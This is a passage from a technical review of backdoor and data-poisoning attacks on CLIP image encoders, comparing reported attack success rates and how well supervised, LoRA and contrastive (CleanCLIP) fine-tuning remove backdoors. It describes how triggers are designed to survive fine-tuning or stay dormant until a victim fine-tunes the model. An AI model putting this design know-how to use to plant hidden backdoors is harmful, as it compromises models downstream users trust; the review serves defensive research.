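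Results for the mmPoison attack confirm this. It puts its trigger only on images of cats during training, and it succeeded zero-shot on just 2.86% of ImageNet but scored 67.95% on the pet photos. All thirteen attacks scored between 55% and 73% on those photos, so the best beats the base rate by about five points and several fall below it. There is also no obvious reason why a backdoor for bananas should lead to dog predictions.

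On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the results are harder to read. The paper names "dog" as a second target label but doesn't describe a model that anyone poisoned towards dogs. The reported success rate is probably the share of triggered images that the probe calls dogs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 47.80% |
| WaNet | 30.81% |
| BadNet | 23.39% |
| BadCLIP | 8.06% |
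| mmPoison | 2.01% |
| Blended | 0.44% |

One of the ten classes is dogs, so mmPoison's 2% suggests that the count leaves out real dogs. By that standard, WaNet and BadNet score well above the base rate, although they had no measurable success on ImageNet, and BadCLIP does worse than either. If the models were all poisoned towards "banana", these numbers suggest that the triggers still disturb the probe's predictions and that the images happen to land in a region it labels "dog". They don't measure the attacker's control over the result.

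CIFAR-100 gives the most useful of the substitute scores. Its classes include several kinds of fruit but not the target, banana, so the score is the share of triggered images classified as something semantically related to the target. The paper doesn't list which classes count, but fruit and vegetables make up only 5% of CIFAR-100's images, so the base rate should be low. BadCLIP++ scored 86.63% and BadCLIP 47.67%, while none of the other eleven attacks exceeded 5%. This matches the ranking on ImageNet and suggests that an attack can work on a task that lacks the target class, as long as the task includes a similar one.

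The last dataset, SVHN, consists of photographed house numbers, and no digit resembles a banana. Liang and colleagues therefore reported the share of triggered images that the probe misclassified and the share that it assigned to the digit it predicted most often. For BadNet, these were 86.92% and 61.55%. The probe misclassified about 41% of ordinary images, so the trigger seems to have roughly doubled the error rate and pushed most images towards one digit.

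That would be a real harm even if the encoder never predicted "banana", but the experiment has no control, because Liang and colleagues don't report how the same triggers affect a clean encoder. A patch may cover part of a digit, and noise over a small, blurry number makes it harder for any encoder to read. VLTrojan, which fooled the zero-shot classifier on only 2.69% of ImageNet images, produced an error rate of 82.08% on SVHN, nearly as high as BadNet's. The second measure probably counts only wrong answers, contrary to its definition. With ten digits, the most common answer must account for at least 10% of images, yet one attack scored 5.92%.

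### Other architectures

Liang and colleagues also reused their poisoned data on four other models. They designed the triggers with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and didn't adapt them to the new models. CLIP ViT-B/32 has a vision transformer as its image encoder. ALBEF and FLAVA add a component that processes image and text together, and UniCL learns from class labels as well as captions. Under a linear probe, the attack success rates were:

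| Attack | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ALBEF | FLAVA | UniCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.05% | 39.91% | 51.43% | 31.33% |
| Blended | 0.04% | 43.35% | 57.25% | 38.16% |
| WaNet | 0.05% | 42.86% | 56.94% | 37.93% |
| BadCLIP | 89.26% | 76.08% | 82.80% | 72.86% |
| BadCLIP++ | 98.74% | 78.87% | 86.11% | 76.92% |

The standard triggers also failed on the other CLIP model, so the result isn't specific to ResNet-50. But on ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL, they worked on 31% to 57% of images. Their failure on CLIP therefore doesn't show that a linear probe is a safe way to use other suspect encoders.

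The experiment doesn't explain the contrast. The extra training objectives in these models may tie images of the same thing more closely together, so that an image that moves towards the word "banana" also moves towards photos of bananas. The paper gives no zero-shot success rates for the four models, so a low score under the probe could mean either that the backdoor failed to carry over or that the model never learned it properly. The first is more likely for ViT-B/32, since Huang and colleagues found that a vision transformer learns a patch easily when it trains on poisoned data from scratch.

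Poisoning also lowered clean accuracy more noticeably on some of these models. With BadNet, it fell from 66.21% to 59.54% on ALBEF and from 80.35% to 75.74% on UniCL. A user with a clean copy for comparison might notice a drop of that size.

### Why the two classifiers can disagree

The CLIP loss only compares similarities within a batch, so an image and its caption don't have to be close in absolute terms. In trained models, image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

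Poisoned captions pull the embeddings of triggered images out of the region of ordinary images and towards the text. This may explain why backdoors that work zero-shot can fail under a linear probe, though none of the studies above has tested this. A zero-shot classifier's class vectors are also in the text region, so the backdoor works there. A probe trains only on clean images, so its training doesn't determine how it classifies embeddings outside their region.

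A made-up example with three classes and three coordinates shows how this can happen:

| Class | Image embedding | Text embedding | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Dog | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (−0.8, −0.6, 0) | (1, −2, 0) |
| Car | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | (−1, 0, 4) |

The first coordinate only separates images from texts, and the other two contain the class information. The zero-shot classifier works despite the gap. A banana image has a similarity of −0.28 to the banana text, −0.64 to the car text and −1 to the dog text, so the classifier picks banana. The first coordinate contributes −0.64 to all three similarities, so it doesn't affect which is highest.

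Now suppose that the poison has moved triggered images all the way to the banana text, at (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Their similarity to the banana text is 1, against 0.64 for car and 0.28 for dog, and the zero-shot classifier assigns them to "banana". The probe multiplies each coordinate by the matching weight and adds up the results:

| Image | Banana score | Dog score | Car score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
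| Clean banana | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | Banana |
| Clean dog | −0.4 | 2.0 | −0.8 | Dog |
| Clean car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Car |
| Triggered image | 0.4 | −2.0 | 0.8 | Car |

The probe classifies every clean image correctly but classifies the triggered image as a car. The attack success rate under this probe would be 0%, even though the trigger overrides the content of every image. If the attacker instead maps triggered images to the same point as the banana images, (0.8, 0.6, 0), both classifiers predict "banana".

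The triggered image scores highest for car because of the weights on the first coordinate. On clean images this coordinate is always 0.8, so its weight adds a constant to each class's score, 0.8 for banana and dog and −0.8 for car. A probe can get the same constants from a bias, which is a fixed number added to the score of a class. With the weights (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 4) and biases of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.8, every clean image gets exactly the same scores as before. But the triggered image now scores 2.0 for banana, −0.4 for dog and −0.8 for car, so this probe classifies it as a banana.

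Two probes can therefore agree on every clean image but disagree on the triggered ones. Testing them on more clean images of this kind wouldn't reveal the difference. The solution a real probe reaches could depend on whether it has a bias, how strongly training penalises large weights, and its initial weights. Choices like these might also have contributed to the gap between 99.14% and 76.00% for BadCLIP.

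### How well the explanation fits

The best evidence for this is that BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, which place triggered images near real banana photos as in the second version of the example, were the only two of the thirteen attacks that worked under the ImageNet probe. But they also differ from the others in other ways, including their captions and how the patch is optimised, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

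The original BadEncoder attack would be a good test of this explanation. It uses reference photos of the target instead of captions, so it should do well under a linear probe. The version in the 2026 experiments reached only 1.38%, but Liang and colleagues describe it as a noise patch paired with the caption "A photo of banana", which sounds much more like ordinary caption poisoning. If so, its failure fits the explanation and is weak evidence about the original attack.

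The model that Bansal and colleagues poisoned from scratch is harder to fit in. They report that its clean banana images sit among the other clean images, at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones. That is a similarity of only 0.25, and yet a probe on a model poisoned in the same way classified 89.81% of triggered images as bananas. Being far from the banana photos evidently isn't enough to make the attack fail. (They plotted the embeddings for the Blended trigger and reported the probe result for BadNet, so the two numbers may not describe the same model.)

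A similarity of 0.25 may not be low for such a model. Carlini and Terzis found an average of about 0.1 between ordinary images in their model, which they also trained on CC3M. For embeddings of length 1, the average similarity between images is roughly the squared length of their mean, so an average of 0.1 limits the component that all images share to a length of about 0.3, compared with 0.8 in the example. A smaller shared component leaves less scope for a probe to go wrong. That could account for the 89.81%, but it makes the failures that Carlini and Terzis saw under the probe harder to explain.

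Their result for targeted poisoning is also hard to explain. Those images had false captions too, and if false captions always pulled an image across the gap, the probe should sometimes have missed them. Perhaps an encoder can move a single image in among the target's real photos by exaggerating features it already associates with the target. A trigger would offer no such features to exaggerate, because it is a new pattern that resembles nothing in the target class.

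The CLIP loss also penalizes moving triggered images all the way to the text. In the example, the triggered image at the banana text has a similarity of 0.28 to the dog text, while the real dog photo has only −0.28. Whenever both images are in the same batch, the model would match the dog's caption to the triggered image, and the loss would rise. Training should therefore stop triggered images well short of the text. With the weights in the table and the second coordinate held at 0.6, the probe switches from "banana" to "car" only once the first coordinate falls below −0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates and may need a much smaller shift, but nobody has measured it.

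A simpler explanation that doesn't involve the gap is also possible. The zero-shot classifier picks the class with the highest similarity, however narrow the lead, and a light fine-tuning run may teach the encoder to move a triggered dog photo's embedding just far enough toward "banana" to put that class ahead. The embedding could still contain the features that distinguish dogs, and a probe that has learned those features from labelled photos might then give the right answer.

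The two explanations could easily be tested by recording the probe's predictions on triggered ImageNet photos. If the trigger shifts the images only slightly, the probe should classify most of them correctly. If it moves them outside the region of ordinary images, many should end up in the same few wrong classes. On SVHN, over 60% of images with the BadNet patch went to one digit. This supports the second explanation, but only weakly, because nobody has run the same images through a clean encoder.

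## Does supervised fine-tuning on clean labelled images remove the backdoor?

Supervised fine-tuning on clean labelled images removed the backdoor in the main published test on CLIP. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned image encoders on clean labelled photos, and triggers that had worked on 84% to almost 100% of images then worked on fewer than 0.25%. But two attacks that edit a CLIP encoder's weights directly worked even after the whole encoder had been trained on clean data, and one of them is meant to start working only after that training.

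A low success rate after fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because the user has replaced the classifier as well as changing the encoder.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. They then trained the image encoder and a classifier on 50,000 ImageNet photos for 10 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before (zero-shot) | Clean accuracy after |
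|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.94% | 0% | 19.06% | 40.86% |
| Blended | 99.45% | 0% | 18.33% | 41.34% |
| WaNet | 99.17% | 0% | 18.83% | 40.43% |
| Label-consistent | 83.58% | 0.17% | 19.33% | 41.42% |

The amount of poison made no visible difference. In further runs with the BadNet trigger, they varied the number of poisoned pairs and the size of the pretraining set:

| Poisoned pairs | All pretraining pairs | ASR before | ASR after |
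|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 million | 95.26% | 0.15% |
| 300 | 3 million | 98.1% | 0.13% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 99.94% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 98.85% | 0.24% |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 99.73% | 0.03% |

With 1,000 classes, a model without a backdoor would score around 0.1% by mistake, so the small differences between these results probably mean nothing.

Fine-tuning on less data also gave an attack success rate of 0% for all four triggers, but clean accuracy was low. The BadNet model reached 21.88% with 10,000 photos. With 5,000 photos, or five per class, it reached only 12.43%, which is below its zero-shot accuracy of 19.06% before fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues suggest that even this little data made the encoder forget much of its pretraining, a common effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If so, fine-tuning removed the backdoor along with much useful knowledge, and the resulting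 model would be of little use.

These experiments cover one architecture, one target class (banana) and one fine-tuning dataset, which includes clean photos of bananas. They don't show whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning for a task that doesn't include bananas.

### Did the encoder change, or only the classifier?

A new classifier can be enough to stop a backdoor from working. After a short poisoned fine-tuning run on OpenAI's CLIP, training a linear probe on the frozen encoder cut the BadNet trigger's success rate from 97% to 0.19%. Someone who had instead fine-tuned that encoder and measured 0% might have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had repaired it.

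For the models poisoned from scratch, the linear probe that Bansal and colleagues trained serves as a partial control, because the trigger still worked under it. Put together, their BadNet results look like this:

| Image encoder | Classifier | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Text encoder | 99.94% |
| Poisoned | New, trained on the fixed encoder | 89.81% |
| Fine-tuned | New, trained together with the encoder | 0% |
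| Fine-tuned | Text encoder | Not tested |

The new classifier alone lowered the success rate by only about ten points, so the change in the encoder probably accounts for most of the remaining drop. This evidence is fairly good but not conclusive, because a classifier that learns while the encoder is changing may treat triggered images quite differently from one trained on a fixed encoder. The paper also gives the fixed-encoder figure only for BadNet.

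The embeddings also show the effect of fine-tuning, without relying on a classifier. For the Blended trigger, the average distance between the embeddings of a photo and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.4 in a CLIP model trained on clean data. Fine-tuning closed roughly three quarters of the gap between the poisoned and clean models, and the triggered images no longer formed a separate cluster.

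However, this distance would also shrink if fine-tuning pulled all embeddings closer together. Something like that may have happened with CleanCLIP, the contrastive repair method from the same paper. Triggered images ended up 0.57 from their own clean copies, but they were just as close to photos of bananas, at about 0.5. Bansal and colleagues don't report two measurements needed to interpret the 0.71: how far apart unrelated photos are in the same fine-tuned model, and how far the trigger moves a photo in a clean model after the same fine-tuning.

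The reported success rates of zero are also slightly odd. The model fine-tuned on 5,000 photos misclassifies nearly 88% of ordinary images, or an average of about 44 images wrongly assigned to each class on the ImageNet validation set. A few dozen triggered photos should therefore be classified as "banana" by chance, giving a success rate of around 0.09%. A true zero would mean that the trigger still has an effect, pushing images away from "banana". The zero could also be due to rounding, since the same table gives an average of 0.04% as 0.

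### The missing test

Pairing the fine-tuned image encoder with the original text encoder and testing it zero-shot would separate the two explanations and fill in the last row of the table. If the model still classified triggered images as "banana", the backdoor would have survived in the encoder. No one appears to have published this test for a poisoned CLIP model.

A low zero-shot attack success rate after fine-tuning is evidence that the backdoor is gone only if zero-shot accuracy on clean images stays reasonably high. Supervised fine-tuning does nothing to keep image embeddings aligned with text embeddings. If the two drift apart, the model will fail on clean images too, and the attack could fail for the same reason. Training a new linear probe on the fine-tuned encoder would be a useful additional test, since it doesn't need the text encoder.

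A better design would avoid the new classifier. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on labelled images while keeping the text encoder frozen. The text encoder can then supply the same class vectors before and after fine-tuning, so any change in the predictions must come from the image encoder. Fine-tuning improved their CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder from 59.58% to 67.23% on ImageNet, so the set-up works as ordinary fine-tuning.

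Their experiment doesn't answer the question, though, because they planted the backdoor during the fine-tuning itself, by poisoning 3% of the labelled images. The BadNet trigger worked on 93.56% of images afterwards. A direct test would be to fine-tune an already poisoned encoder in the same way on clean images, then measure the attack success rate.

Work on ordinary image classifiers gives a reason to want such a test. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked inside classifiers that had been through various repair methods. They compared the activity of the neurons most affected by the trigger in the repaired model (D), the original backdoored model (A) and a clean model (C), and defined a backdoor existence coefficient:

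$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

Here $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ measures the similarity between the layer-$l$ activations of the repaired and backdoored models on triggered images, and $N$ is the number of layers. The coefficient is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored model.

FST, one of the methods, resets the classifier's final layer, which is similar to a CLIP user adding a new classifier. It cut the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.26% to 2.40%, but the coefficient remained high. Zhu and colleagues think FST mainly disrupts the backdoor's effect at the output and leaves much of the backdoor in place in earlier layers.

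They also showed that small changes to the trigger could bring the success rate after FST back up to 96.49%. This is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than it seems, because small, carefully chosen changes can fool clean models too. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, the same procedure succeeded on 85.00% of images with a clean model and 93.92% with repaired ones. The internal similarity is better evidence, but nobody seems to have measured it in a CLIP encoder after supervised fine-tuning.

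### An attack that full fine-tuning doesn't remove

The backdoors that Bansal and colleagues tested came from false or selected captions. An attacker who publishes a model can modify the weights directly and choose a trigger intended to survive fine-tuning.

In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed an attack called TransTroj to survive fine-tuning. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel by at most 10 out of 255 brightness levels. They first optimised the pattern so that a clean encoder already placed triggered images near photos of the target class, then trained the encoder to place them closer still. The idea is that a user's own photos of the target class will help maintain the backdoor during fine-tuning.

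They tested a backdoored CLIP image encoder on three datasets of everyday objects and animals. For the last row of the table, they trained the whole image encoder for 20 passes on clean data:

| Use of the encoder | CIFAR-100 ASR | Caltech 101 ASR | Caltech 256 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New classifier, fixed encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 98.85% | 99.11% |

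After fine-tuning, accuracy on ordinary images was between 0.5 and 1.7 points lower than with a clean encoder. The learning rate for CLIP was 0.00001, a tenth of what Bansal and colleagues used, but that probably doesn't explain why the attack survived. With its standard settings, TransTroj also worked on at least 97% of images when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 at 0.0001.

Control over the encoder's weights isn't enough by itself for a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. With a fixed patch instead of the optimised trigger on the ResNet-18, the success rate after fine-tuning was 68.84% on CIFAR-100 but only 10.94% on Caltech 101 and 6.29% on Caltech 256. BadEncoder, the older attack that edits an encoder's weights, worked on less than half a percent of images in each of six tasks after full fine-tuning of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

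Some of TransTroj's success may not depend on the altered weights. The trigger is designed to resemble the target class even to a clean encoder, so it could also work on a model fine-tuned from a clean copy. Wang and colleagues don't report results for such a model. Fine-tuning doesn't protect the user either way, but the figures may overstate how much of the backdoor persists in the weights.

### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

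Someone might detect a working backdoor in an encoder before it is fine-tuned. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by making an encoder whose trigger has no effect at release but becomes active once a victim fine-tunes all the weights on clean images.

The attacker simulates several versions of the victim's fine-tuning and looks for a faint trigger pattern that works on all of them. They then train the encoder on both the backdoor and a task like the victim's, and finally train it to stop responding to the trigger. The attacker intends the victim's fine-tuning to undo this last step while leaving the backdoor intact.

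The CLIP experiments used two datasets. RESISC contains aerial and satellite images in 45 classes, and the attack's target class was "parking lot". Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph node tissue in two classes, and the target was "no tumor", so a successful attack would make the model miss a tumor.

On RESISC, the trigger worked on 6.11% of images with the released model and on 60.41% after the victim fine-tuned it, while clean accuracy reached 95.10%. On Camelyon17, the trigger's success rate rose from 12.90% to 73.30%, with a clean accuracy of 99.27%. In both cases, the attacker and the victim used different images from the same dataset.

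Jin and colleagues also tested two harder cases. In one, the attacker prepared the encoder with RESISC and the victim fine-tuned it on UC Merced, a separate set of aerial images that also includes parking lots. In the other, the victim fine-tuned the encoder on Camelyon17 images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth.

Their ordinary success rate includes images that already belong to the target class. About half of the Camelyon17 images show no tumour, so a trigger that did nothing would still score around 50%. They therefore added a stricter flip rate. With $y$ as the true class, $t$ as the target, $f$ as the fine-tuned model and $\delta$ as the trigger, it is

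$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\#\{y\neq t,\ f(x)\neq t,\ f(x+\delta)=t\}}{\#\{y\neq t\}}$$

An image counts as a success only if it doesn't belong to the target class, the model doesn't assign it to that class without the trigger, and the trigger changes the answer to the target. The table compares the new attack with three older ones that were also meant to take effect in fine-tuned models, called FAB, Hibernated and Latent:

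| Attack on CLIP | RESISC, ASR | UC Merced, ASR | UC Merced, flip rate | Camelyon17, new hospital, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 60.41% | 61.04% | 48.91% | 73.32% |
| FAB | 2.01% | 5.34% | 0.27% | 63.99% |
| Hibernated | 2.10% | 5.33% | 0.02% | 60.32% |
| Latent | 1.88% | 6.20% | 0.62% | 45.63% |

The older attacks failed on the aerial images. Their success rates of around 2% and 5% roughly match the shares of real parking-lot images in the two datasets, and their flip rates on UC Merced are close to zero. This fits the attacks' design, since FAB and Hibernated rely on the victim's task being similar to the pretraining task, and Latent relies on the victim leaving part of the encoder frozen.

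Poison-then-Hide's advantage is less certain on the new hospital's images. Its flip rate was 17.33 points higher than that of the best older attack. But its ordinary success rate averaged 72.14% over ten pairs of runs, against 65.34% for FAB, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.0625). Results also varied a lot between runs on the aerial images from UC Merced, where the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate was about 32% to 66%.

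### Was the backdoor really dormant?

The evidence that the backdoor works after fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning activates it. Before fine-tuning, the released CLIP model classified only 2.27% of ordinary RESISC images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among 45 classes. On Camelyon17, it scored 39.66%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The model had no working classifier for either task, so a low attack success rate at that stage reveals little about the encoder.

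Before fine-tuning, FAB's trigger appeared to work on 99.96% of RESISC images. But the model's accuracy on ordinary images was 2.11%, almost exactly the share of parking lots in the data, so it may have classified every image as a parking lot, with or without the trigger.

A linear probe on the released encoder would also help show whether fine-tuning activated the backdoor. If the trigger worked under the probe, the backdoor was already active in the encoder, and any working classifier would have exposed it. If the trigger worked only after full fine-tuning, updating the encoder must have activated the backdoor. Jin and colleagues don't report such a test.

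They found CLIP harder to attack than a ResNet-50, on which the trigger reached 87.05% on RESISC, and suggest that CLIP's representations change more during fine-tuning. But in their own results, fine-tuning on RESISC reduced the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.58% to 28.96%, and CLIP's only from 85.64% to 85.20%. By that measure, CLIP's encoder hardly changed, so this would be a mild test of whether a backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

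The CLIP model was OpenAI's image encoder after other people had already fine-tuned it on ImageNet, so it was closer to an ordinary image classifier than to the original CLIP. The result may not carry over to an encoder that comes straight from image-text training.

### What the attacker needs to know

Poison-then-Hide requires control over the published weights, so someone who can only plant image-caption pairs on the web can't use it. The attacker also has to guess the victim's type of task and a class it will contain, and to collect similar images.

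Tests on a ResNet-18 trained to classify digits show how closely the attacker's data must match the victim's. When both used photographed house numbers, the flip rate was 45.22%. When the victim fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits, the rate dropped to 0.04%, although the ten classes were the same. The attacker doesn't need much data, however. With 3,000 images of house numbers, about 1/200 as many as the victim had, the ordinary success rate was still 55.29%.

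The backdoor can also disappear if the victim happens to have the same images as the attacker. On RESISC, the flip rate was 99.64% with no overlap and zero when the victim's data included every image the attacker had poisoned, correctly labelled. With a quarter of those images, it averaged 45.77% but varied widely between runs. An attacker who collects images from a popular public dataset therefore risks losing the backdoor.

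### Fine-tuning only part of the encoder

Many users don't train the whole encoder, because it takes too much memory and computing time. They may train only the last few layers, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction. For a layer with a $d\times d$ weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has size $d\times r$, $A$ has size $r\times d$, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. With $d=768$ and $r=8$, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%.

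There seem to be no published results on how partial fine-tuning or LoRA affects a backdoor in a CLIP encoder, but related experiments suggest both remove backdoors less reliably than full fine-tuning. *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) tested a backdoored vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the whole model cut the attack success rate to 0%, while fine-tuning only the last three layers or using LoRA left it at 100%. Clean accuracy was about 98% in all three cases, so a user who didn't know the trigger wouldn't notice the difference.

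Jin and colleagues tried LoRA once, on the ResNet-18 with house numbers. After they trained 2.54% of the parameters, the attack success rate was 54.98%, almost the same as the 54.10% after full fine-tuning. Their attack is designed to survive full fine-tuning, so this mainly shows that LoRA doesn't remove the backdoor either.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that in language models, too, full fine-tuning makes a model forget a backdoor more thoroughly than LoRA does. It argues that low rank alone doesn't explain LoRA's failures well, although a common explanation is that full fine-tuning can overwrite the poisoned weights while a low-rank correction is too limited to cancel their effect. To suppress a backdoor directly, the correction would have to act on the specific directions in the weights that the trigger uses, and these are hard to find without knowing the trigger.

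The same difficulty should arise in CLIP and would matter most for encoders poisoned from scratch. In the BadNet model of Bansal and colleagues, the trigger worked on 89.81% of images when the encoder stayed fixed and on none after full fine-tuning. Partial fine-tuning and LoRA fall between these two cases, so a user who chooses them to save memory could keep much of the backdoor.

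## How much does contrastive fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs remove?

Contrastive fine-tuning with the ordinary CLIP loss hardly weakened the BadNet, Blended and WaNet triggers in models poisoned from scratch. In models poisoned by fine-tuning, the same loss cut these three triggers' success rates by about a third to nearly 100%, depending on the trigger and the study, though it weakened some other triggers far less. Adding a self-supervised term, as CleanCLIP does, reduced the three success rates to between 0% and 26%.

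These figures are easier to interpret than those for supervised fine-tuning, because no new classifier replaces the text encoder.

### The CLIP loss on its own

Bansal and colleagues trained models on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned examples, then fine-tuned both encoders for 10 passes over 100,000 clean pairs. The attack success rate fell from 99.94% to 99.8% for BadNet, from 99.45% to 99.0% for Blended, and from 99.17% to 98.0% for WaNet. It fell from 83.58% to 70.12% for the label-consistent attack, which was the weakest of the four before fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in each case.

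Clean pairs give training little reason to change the backdoor, because the trigger never appears in them. A simplified encoder shows why. Suppose it computes

$$f(x)=g(x)+\max(0,\;w\cdot x-c)\,b$$

where $g(x)$ is the ordinary embedding of image $x$, $w\cdot x$ measures how closely the image matches the trigger, $c$ is a threshold, and $b$ points towards the banana captions. Let $w\cdot x$ be 0.2 for ordinary photos and 1.5 for triggered ones, with $c=0.5$. The second term then adds $b$ to the embedding of every triggered photo and nothing to that of an ordinary one. Small changes to $w$, $c$ or $b$ make no difference to ordinary photos, so the gradient of the loss on clean pairs is exactly zero for all three. Training could continue indefinitely without touching the backdoor.

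AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that play no role in processing the data. But with the settings in *CleanerCLIP* (2024), a later study of CLIP repair, it would shrink such a weight by at most 3.5% over the whole run.

In real encoders, the weights that detect a backdoor's trigger also help to recognise ordinary things, so training on clean pairs can damage the backdoor by accident. Liang and colleagues tested this for BadCLIP, the attack with an optimised patch, by comparing the gradient of the loss on clean pairs with the gradient on triggered ones. The average cosine between them was −0.001, so to a first approximation, a training step on clean data neither strengthens nor weakens that backdoor on average. Individual batches varied, with a quarter of the cosines below −0.12 and a quarter above 0.11.

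The amount of accidental damage should depend on how far the weights move. In the 2023 experiment they probably moved very little. The 100,000 clean pairs were part of CC3M, so the model had already trained on each of them 64 times and had little left to learn from them.

### Adding a self-supervised term

CleanCLIP gives the encoders something new to learn. Besides matching images with captions, the model has to match each image with an altered copy of itself, and each caption with an altered copy of itself:

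$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

Here $\tilde I_k$ and $\tilde T_k$ are the embeddings of the altered copies of image $k$ and caption $k$. Each fraction is the probability that the model picks the right copy out of all the copies in the batch. Bansal and colleagues altered the images with AutoAugment, which applies random changes such as rotation, shearing and shifts in colour and contrast. They altered the captions with EDA, which replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes a few words. The full CleanCLIP loss adds this term to the ordinary one:

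$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ of the self-supervised term is 1 unless stated otherwise. They also trained with each part alone, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy:

| Trigger | CLIP loss only | Self-supervised term only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
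| BadNet | 99.8% / 18.49% | 0.9% / 13.05% | 10.46% / 18.10% |
| Blended | 99.0% / 17.83% | 0.5% / 11.09% | 9.8% / 18.14% |
| WaNet | 98.0% / 17.87% | 0.02% / 12.79% | 0.1% / 18.69% |
| Label-consistent | 70.12% / 18.43% | 0.9% / 13.43% | 11.08% / 18.99% |

The self-supervised term nearly eliminated the backdoors by itself but cost about a third of the model's accuracy. It contains no comparison between images and text, so nothing holds the two encoders together. If training rotated all the image embeddings by some rotation $R$, the term wouldn't change, because

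$$\langle RI_j,R\tilde I_k\rangle=\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle$$

The images would no longer match their captions, and zero-shot classification would become less accurate. This mismatch can't fully explain the low success rates, because the BadNet model kept more than two thirds of its accuracy while the trigger lost 99% of its effect.

With both parts, the CLIP loss preserves the link between images and text, and accuracy stays within a point of its starting value. The loss also seems to preserve some of the backdoor, since the BadNet trigger still works on 10.46% of images, about a hundred times the rate expected from a clean model.

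Bansal and colleagues explain that the backdoor depends on a false association between image and text, which weakens when each encoder learns from its own kind of data. This doesn't explain how a loss term computed without the trigger can affect the backdoor. In the simplified encoder above, the alterations could provide the necessary gradient. Sharpening or a strong change in contrast might make an ordinary photo look slightly more like the trigger, raising $w\cdot x$ from 0.2 to 0.6. The altered copy's embedding then moves by $0.1b$, away from the original photo's. This mismatch makes the gradient nonzero, and training reduces the mismatch by weakening the detector.

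The repair also held when a trained classifier replaced the text encoder. A linear probe on the poisoned BadNet encoder labelled 89.81% of triggered images "banana", compared with only 3.73% for a probe on the repaired encoder, with accuracy still at 40%. But using the term during pretraining on the poisoned data left the BadNet trigger working on 90.72% of images.

### Weight, data and poison

When Bansal and colleagues raised the weight of the self-supervised term from 0.5 to 8 for the Blended trigger, the attack success rate fell steadily and clean accuracy hardly changed. AdamW largely cancels out the overall scale of the gradient, so a higher weight changes the direction of each step much more than its size. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the term itself weakens the Blended backdoor. For BadNet, the attack success rate fell only slightly, from 10.46% with a weight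 of 1 to 7.7% with a weight of 8.

They also varied the number of clean pairs. The step counts below assume the standard 10 passes and batches of 64:

| Clean pairs | Steps | BadNet ASR | Blended ASR | WaNet ASR | Label-consistent ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 53.00% | 5.9% | 0.16% | 27.52% |
| 50,000 | 7,800 | 50.32% | 1.74% | 0.02% | 20.28% |
| 100,000 | 15,600 | 10.46% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 11.08% |

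More pairs also meant more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of longer training. The effect was also irregular, since going from 10,000 to 50,000 pairs barely changed the BadNet trigger's success rate, but the next 50,000 cut it by 40 points. The Blended figure for 100,000 pairs is 7.2% here but 9.8% in the paper's main results, although the settings appear to be the same.

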